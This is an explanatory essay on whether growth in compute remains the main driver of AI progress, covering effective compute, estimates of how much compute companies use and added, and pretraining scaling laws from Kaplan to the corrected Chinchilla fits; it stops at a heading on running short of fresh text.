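# How to tell whether more computing power is still the main driver of AI progress

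## What it means for compute to be the main driver

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other output by predicting it piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them, and most of what people have called AI progress since about 2020 is progress in these models. Building one takes data, training methods and a lot of computing power. Researchers call this computing power "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers. The research group Epoch AI tracks the inputs to AI development. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, puts growth in the compute used to build frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020 and describes the story of progress as "dominated by scale".

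But methods and data also improved over the same years, possibly faster. Whether the dashboard's phrase is right depends on how one interprets it and which compute one counts.

### Where the compute goes

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) applies the rule of thumb that training a model of N parameters on T tokens takes about 6NT operations. The paper's small model has 124 million parameters and goes through 20 billion tokens, so its pretraining takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

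In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks that a program can score, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. RL uses compute both to generate the attempts and to learn from them. Generating them takes only about 2NT operations, a third of what training on the same tokens takes, but the attempts are long and numerous. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements from each stage of building Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Attempts by the reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the chips assigned to training sat idle about three quarters of the time.

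Even so, RL used a small part of the compute. Training the base of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip), and further training for the reasoning version added about 97,000. At the leading companies, the balance between pretraining and later training has been shifting. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in everything after it until around September 2024, when new reasoning methods made the later stages worth scaling up.

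Inference means running a finished model. It again takes about 2NT operations, but this computation is repeated for every query, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on training models.

The final training runs that produce released models account for a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Whether compute grew can therefore depend on whether one counts only the final run or all R&D. GPT-5 very likely took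 less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on many useful tasks, while OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Companies and newspapers often give a model's size in parameters, but some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Mistral's Large 4 activates 52 billion of its trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. In such a model, compute depends on the active parameters and memory depends on the total, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Using the full trillion in the 6NT rule would therefore overstate Large 4's training compute about nineteenfold.

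Developers have greatly increased the rule's second factor, T, the number of training tokens. A common reference point, which *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) takes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is about 20 training tokens per active parameter. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model described in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), has 3.3 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or nearly 11,000 per active parameter. This training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model of about 77 billion parameters at the 20-to-1 ratio. Training a small model for this long can be worthwhile because it needs less compute to answer each query.

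With RL and reasoning, a model's size no longer indicates how much compute is used to train or run it. Three more weeks of RL raised Mistral's model from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a terminal, with no change in size. The released version also has low, medium and high reasoning modes, so the same model can use quite different amounts of compute on the same question.

### Software progress and effective compute

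Researchers compare compute with other sources of progress, such as better training methods and cleaner data, by measuring how much compute those improvements save. When one kind of model is trained at several compute budgets, its capability can be plotted against training compute on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The results lie along a rising line. A better training method or cleaner data raises the line, because models trained with the same compute are now more capable. This is equivalent to shifting the line to the left, since a given level of capability now takes less compute. If a level that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations now takes 10²⁴, the efficiency gain is 3×.

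*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) defines software progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, through better algorithms or data. It defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If new software is three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁴ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁴ operations with the old software. Companies also report such gains. Meta said its rebuilt methods match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026).

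However, researchers can't directly measure software progress across the whole field. They usually estimate it by taking the gain in capability, subtracting what added compute should have produced, and attributing the remainder to software. If they undercount the added compute, they overestimate software progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare this estimate to the Solow residual in economics, the part of growth that added labour and capital do not explain.

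Distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's output, is the awkward case. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, used 3% of the larger model's training compute and kept 97% of its capabilities. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold in efficiency, but only because the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also doesn't advance the frontier, because it reduces the compute needed only for levels of capability that the larger model has already reached.

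### Three claims in one phrase

"Compute is the main driver" can mean that added compute accounts for the largest share of growth in effective compute. It can also mean that another tenfold increase in compute still produces a gain worth the price, or that progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing. People switch between these meanings, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

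The share claim takes only arithmetic. Compute and software multiply, so their growth factors add up once one takes logarithms. With training compute growing 5× a year and software 3×, effective compute grows 15×, and compute's share is

log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 59%.

The 3× is an older estimate for pretraining. Ho's best guess for all of training is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Over that range the answer changes sides:

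| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% |
| 5× | 25× | 50% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% |

Compute is the main driver if software improves by less than 5× a year. Over a longer span, compute probably contributed more than software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of seven orders of magnitude from compute in about a decade, compared with a 22,000-fold gain (about 4.3 orders of magnitude) from algorithms. By the same arithmetic, compute accounts for about 62% of the total.

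Compute's share of the growth does not measure the returns to compute. Suppose capability rises by k points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A tenfold increase in either input then adds k points, so k cancels out of the share. Compute could account for 59% of the growth whether a tenfold increase improved capability greatly or hardly at all. The claim about returns concerns the size of k, what a point is worth, and what the next tenfold increase costs.

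Using compute's share of progress to estimate how much progress depends on compute assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate without any growth in compute, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Under this assumption, if training compute stopped growing, progress in this simple model would fall to 41% of its old pace if software improves 3× a year, or 59% if it improves 10×. Whether that counts as a sharp slowdown is a matter of judgment.

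### Why the sum misleads when the two interact

Treating software progress as a leftward shift assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate but also considers a steeper new line. The efficiency gain would then grow with the amount of compute used, so no single number could describe it.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap grew because the training runs got bigger, not because anyone invented anything new, but an analyst working from a list of released models would record the increase as software progress.

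Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the past efficiency gains they can explain, measured in logarithms. The first is the Transformer, and the second is a later correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. The 88% is quite uncertain because their largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters and they extrapolated from there. Still, it is fairly clear that a simple split of progress between compute and software overstates software's share, since that share includes gains that appeared only because compute grew.

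Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. The usual model of capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and either factor can raise C without limit. Their version is C = min(A, T) × T. If A is a hundredth of T and improves tenfold a year, capability keeps rising for two years after compute freezes, then stops at T².

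The measurement problem is worse if A has already overtaken T. Capability, C, is then T². An analyst who estimates software in the usual way, by dividing C by T, gets T. The analyst therefore reports that software is improving 5× a year, the same rate as compute, and credits the two equally, although progress would end when compute stopped growing. So the share claim can fail or end in a tie even when the dependence claim holds completely.

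The real world is presumably somewhere between the two formulas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that methods that do not need large scale together gave a gain of up to 3.5× on small models, and concludes that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and that on a fixed budget they would look for other methods. This is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it because the leading companies have not had to work on a fixed budget.

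Software progress also depends on compute because researchers have to test new methods before they trust them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that some innovations take very large amounts of compute to develop. A freeze on final training runs alone would let this work continue, but a freeze on all R&D compute would probably slow software progress too. The share calculation would not show this.

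### What the evidence has to settle

The useful measurements of returns to compute hold methods fixed and vary only compute. They should be made separately for pretraining, RL and inference, because a tenfold increase in compute may still improve results in one but no longer in another. They also need to cover large scales, because a method's gain on a small model is a weak guide to its gain on a model that uses a million times more compute.

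The cost of finishing a task is separate from training efficiency. OpenAI long ago described a pattern in which a new capability first takes heavy compute, and refined versions then become much cheaper to deploy. A user's bill also depends on how many tokens each attempt takes and how many attempts fail. For instance, Mistral's Large 4 scores about as well as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on an index of coding agents while using 47% fewer tokens per task, a saving that per-token prices don't show. Cheaper tokens may not lower the total bill for a completed task if attempts are also getting longer.

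Catch-up also needs its own measurements, because matching a capability is easier than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025, far faster than the older pretraining estimate of 3× a year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that a leading company may slow its followers by keeping its data and methods to itself. A short lag behind the leader could mean that methods spread quickly, that followers distil the leader's models, or that followers have bought enough chips. Compute would decide who keeps up only in the last case.

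## Records of how much compute is being added

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much compute they used to train their current models. Outsiders estimate it from chips, electricity, buildings and company accounts. These estimates are accurate enough to show that compute has grown very fast, but an estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two.

### How outsiders estimate compute

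The most direct estimate of a training run multiplies hardware by time and by utilisation:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips. They assume less for RL, although their post gives 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. So even someone who knew a company's chips and schedule would be unsure how much compute the run used, especially if much of the training was RL.

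The 6NT rule estimates a model's training compute from its parameter count and number of training tokens, without any hardware data. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. It withheld both numbers for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic and Google also keep theirs secret. The rule still works for many open-weight models, meaning those whose trained parameters anyone can download. It leaves out the compute used for RL, abandoned runs and generating synthetic training data.

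Chip sales can be used to estimate how much computing power is being added worldwide. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' financial reports to estimate how many chips of each type they sold per quarter, assuming that sales were even within each reporting period. It then converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. This conversion matters because computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. A larger error comes from treating sold chips as running, since they take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million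 of them were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million.

Electricity use is the best guide to OpenAI's total computing power. The company disclosed that its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That implies a gigawatt supported about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and more than 900,000 in 2025, because newer chips do more work per watt. These estimates therefore depend on which chips OpenAI had, and the 90% interval for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

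Company accounts are more reliable, but they record money rather than operations. Converting one to the other is imprecise because the price of an hour on an H100 ranges from about $1.50 to $3. The accounting categories can also be unclear. Leaked figures for OpenAI in 2024 list $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", with no explanation of the difference. Epoch AI assumed that the company was spreading research costs over two years, so it doubled the second figure and added it to the first, for an estimate of $5 billion for R&D.

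### A worked estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without saying how much compute it took. Epoch AI estimates that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. These are 10th and 90th percentiles, which rest partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Suppose there were 60,000 chips running for 120 days at 30% utilisation. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 120 days is 1.037 × 10⁷ seconds, so the run took

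60,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1.037 × 10⁷ × 0.30 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

The same GPT-4.5 training run comes to about 173 million GPU-hours, or roughly $350 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) that cost about $500 million.

The low end of every range, with 15% utilisation, gives 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the high end, with 35%, gives 5 × 10²⁶. But the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

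Ratios between models can be more reliable, because an error in utilisation cancels if it affects both. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good, so GPT-4 took roughly 0.8 million H100-days. On the assumptions above, GPT-4.5 took 7.2 million, about nine times as many. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump".

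### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates, all of which people cite as the growth of AI compute:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2023 to 2025 |
| World stock of AI compute | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
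| Inference capacity for AI agents | 4.6× | latest year |
| Raw 8-bit compute, for comparison with inference capacity | 2.6× | latest year |

Training compute grows faster than chip sales mostly because of spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5× a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.49× as much performance each year. Multiplying these gives 5.2×, close to the observed growth in training compute. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, the growth rate of chip sales. Chips improve at roughly the same rate for everyone, but developers' spending on the largest runs has an annual growth factor about twice that of the industry's spending on data centres.

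The world's stock of compute has grown faster than quarterly sales because of a surge in 2023, when sales grew about 6×. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Inference capacity grows faster than raw compute because writing text depends heavily on memory speed. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Moving its 500 gigabytes of parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds per step, however many users share the rack, and the chips spend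 longer moving data than calculating while they write. Faster memory therefore lets the chips produce more tokens even if they calculate no faster.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduces an index that rates chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combines this index with chip sales to get the 4.6× figure. That figure is less certain than the longer trends. Six months earlier, Epoch AI had modelled inference capacity as growing 3.4× a year, no faster than compute. The earlier model treated slow communication between chips as a fixed loss, which may explain part of the difference. If the higher figure is right, it matters for training too, since RL spends most of its time on inference.

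### How long training can outgrow supply

If training compute grows 5× a year and new supply grows 2.5×, the share of the world's chips needed for the largest run doubles each year. That can continue for some time because the share is still small. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do about 100 times as much in 120 days at 30% utilisation. At these rates, one run would need every AI chip in the world after six to seven years.

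No company has every chip, so the practical limit comes sooner. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 120 days, five times the total used to train Grok 4. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 4× a year, training runs growing 5× a year would take more than seven years to use up that margin. If its compute grew only 2.5× a year, the margin would last about two and a half years.

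A company can increase its compute faster than the industry only for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start at 20%, quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, and reach about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5× a year, they would get there in three. They could keep quadrupling after that only if the whole industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

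Epoch AI concludes that growth in compute at this pace "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". This is hard to reconcile with its own dashboard, where the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". According to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a study of Anthropic's expansion, money is probably not the immediate obstacle. Demand from users may be a more pressing one, because the number of tokens they request has been growing by about 10× a year, and the chips that serve them are unavailable for training.

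### GPT-5 and the largest runs since

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. By the formula above, 200,000 H100s at 30% utilisation would take more than six months to finish the run. OpenAI also needed its chips to run experiments and serve users.

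OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training that uses the new methods. The estimate is rough because it relies on limited data and varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that running the necessary experiments and preparing the training data would have taken too long, given the pressure from competitors.

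GPT-5 therefore doesn't clearly support either side. It beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but the methods behind it also gave developers a new way to use compute. By one estimate, developers were scaling up RL tenfold every four months. Epoch AI expected this to bring total training compute back to its old trend, probably with GPT-6.

It is hard to check whether that happened. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing 5× a year after its release in July 2025, the largest would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. But You's forecast did not include even a 10²⁷ pretraining run until 2027. The 5× trend and the forecast can both be right only if RL now takes most of the training compute. Otherwise, growth has slowed or the forecast was too cautious. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025,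 so its 5× rate is less reliable for the period since then.

The largest known data centre now has enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so at 30% utilisation the whole site could finish the run in about 26 days.

Even a perfect list of training runs would not show that compute caused the gains, or how much it contributed, because methods, data and the number of researchers grew over the same years. The 5× trend also follows the models that used the most compute, which were often not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Grok 4 used far more, but observers did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that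 xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Compute could still be important, since a model with more compute and worse methods can perform only as well as one with less compute and better methods.

### How companies divide their compute

A company's total compute is also a poor guide to how much it spends on developing models, because the share that goes to R&D changes. On Epoch AI's reading of the leaked figures, about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D in 2024 and about a quarter to inference. In 2025 the split was roughly even. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute that year, so about $8 billion went to R&D, up from $5 billion in 2024. Total compute spending more than doubled, while the R&D portion rose by only about 60%.

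OpenAI spent about $500 million, a tenth of its 2024 R&D spending, on final training runs, most of it on GPT-4.5 by the estimate above. Because this share is small, companies could train larger models without buying more chips by running fewer experiments. The comparable figures for the Chinese companies are less certain than they look. MiniMax's 23% depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. These are all shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual operations, because experiments usually leave chips idle more often.

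Anthropic's filing to sell shares gives more recent figures. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The third-quarter spending was 58% of that quarter's revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

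Investors can therefore see more of the spending than they could two years ago, but researchers can see less of the training because companies no longer publish parameter counts, numbers of training tokens or the compute of the final run for their leading closed models. Of the five largest developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity in electrical power year by year. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that companies report how they allocate compute, and it released a snapshot of its own allocation. In one week of July, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Readers can't work out from either percentage how much compute went into any particular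 Claude model.

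## Scaling experiments in pretraining

In a scaling experiment, researchers change the size of the training run while keeping the methods and the source of text the same, and measure how the result changes. They have done this most thoroughly for pretraining, where the result is a single number, the loss.

The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30 nats, and one that gave each 13.5% would have a loss of 2.00 nats.

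### How the experiment works

In the best-known example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. For one part of the study, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. Under the 6NT rule, a model twice as large gets half as many tokens for the same compute. The smallest models did badly because they had too little capacity, and the largest because they were trained on too little text. At each budget, loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, and the best size is the one with the lowest loss.

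"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) compared models of different sizes at each of nine computing budgets and fitted a curve through the best size at each budget. DeepMind extended the curve to the much larger budget it had already used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. The curve implied that a model a quarter of that size, trained on more than four times as much text, would do better. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher.

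### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (the T in 6NT). E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α near 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^α by about a fifth and leaves B/D^β unchanged, so a developer with more compute needs to increase both parameters and training tokens.

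### Kaplan, Chinchilla and two corrections

Researchers disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such laws for language models, based on work at OpenAI. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The paper recommended putting most new compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. By then, developers had trained GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, far too few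 by the new estimate.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found another explanation that accounts for more of the gap. Kaplan's team had left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process, out of its count of model size. This omission makes little difference for large models, but many of Kaplan's models were tiny, and embeddings make up a large share of a tiny model's parameters.

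Pearce and Song tested whether model size and parameter counting could explain why Kaplan's results differ from Chinchilla's. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of Kaplan's sizes and counted parameters Kaplan's way. In the simulation, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

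Chinchilla's published constants were wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. The published formula fitted these runs poorly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause: their fitting program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The same mistake had produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula agrees with the 20-to-1 ratio:

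L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a run that balanced model size and training data well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, but it scored seven points higher on MMLU.

### What ten times more compute buys

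The corrected constants also show how quickly the returns to compute diminish. For a budget of C operations, the best run is the one that minimises L while keeping 6ND equal to C. The minimum comes where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, meaning that a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost. At 10²¹ operations this gives 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, so

L = 1.8172 + 0.2503 + 0.2380 = 2.3055.

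The next two budgets work the same way. The last column shows each loss as a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean).

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Drop | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.3055 | – | 10.0% |
| 10²² | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 2.1411 | 0.164 | 11.8% |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 566 billion | 2.0321 | 0.109 | 13.1% |

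The second tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only two thirds as much as the first. It also requires ten times as many added operations, so each added operation lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much. The scaling law still holds exactly, because every tenfold increase shrinks the part of the loss above the floor E by the same 34%.

Smaller gains from each larger model therefore don't show that scaling has stopped working. The formula predicts that going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would lower the loss by only 0.032 nats, though this extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit it. That reduction is still slightly larger than the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. Whether it justifies spending ten times as much depends on what the better model can do, which the formula doesn't predict.

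### When a large run misses its forecast

The scaling law would fail if large runs landed above the predicted loss curve and the gap grew with run size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for this trend in the errors, since it can show that the curve's slope or floor is changing. A single bad run is weaker evidence, because the cause may be a bug or a poor forecast.

The strictest public test is Delphi, a set of open models built for scaling experiments. Its developers fitted a scaling law to small runs and published a forecast before training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. The forecast used runs with about 300 times less compute and was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models. So with a good training recipe, loss can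 follow the predicted curve up to at least 10²³ operations.

But the choice of fit mattered a lot. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that across Delphi's seven large test runs, the team's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149. The second error is larger than the whole gain from 10²² to 10²³ in the table above, though the comparison is loose because the text and tokens differ from Hoffmann's. Anyone relying on the plain formula could have concluded that the trend had broken when it had not.

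Leaving out the floor causes the same kind of false alarm. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without a floor to small models from Pythia, an older family of open models, to forecast how larger ones would perform on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The forecast for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low, so an ordinary run looked like a failure. Adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6%. The paper also fitted Hoffmann's runs up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger runs with an average error of 1.3%, or 0.8% with a more flexible curve.

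A more flexible formula doesn't always help. *Skaling* (2026) lets the model-size and data terms interact. On one collection of runs, this cut the error for the most distant predictions about sixfold when the formula was fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, but hardly reduced it when the formula was fitted to the full set.

A bigger worry is that several formulas can fit the same small runs equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of runs for formulas that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit, then extended them to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic formula required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. With training compute growing 5× a year, that gap equals about one and a half to three years of growth. Some of the spread came from imperfect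 fitting, but even in an artificial example where both formulas were within 1% of the best possible fit, they differed 75-fold.

The two Chinchilla fits diverge as compute grows. At 10²¹ operations, the 2022 constants and the corrected ones give losses only 0.010 nats apart. At 10²⁶ the gap is 0.085, and the old constants predict a loss of 1.79, which is below the lowest loss possible under the corrected formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of the field that likewise found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and were unreliable when they came from small models.

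Delphi's largest run used about 5,000 times less compute than Grok 4, so public experiments can't establish whether the scaling curve still holds at the frontier. Testing that directly requires the companies' own loss curves.

### Running short of fresh text

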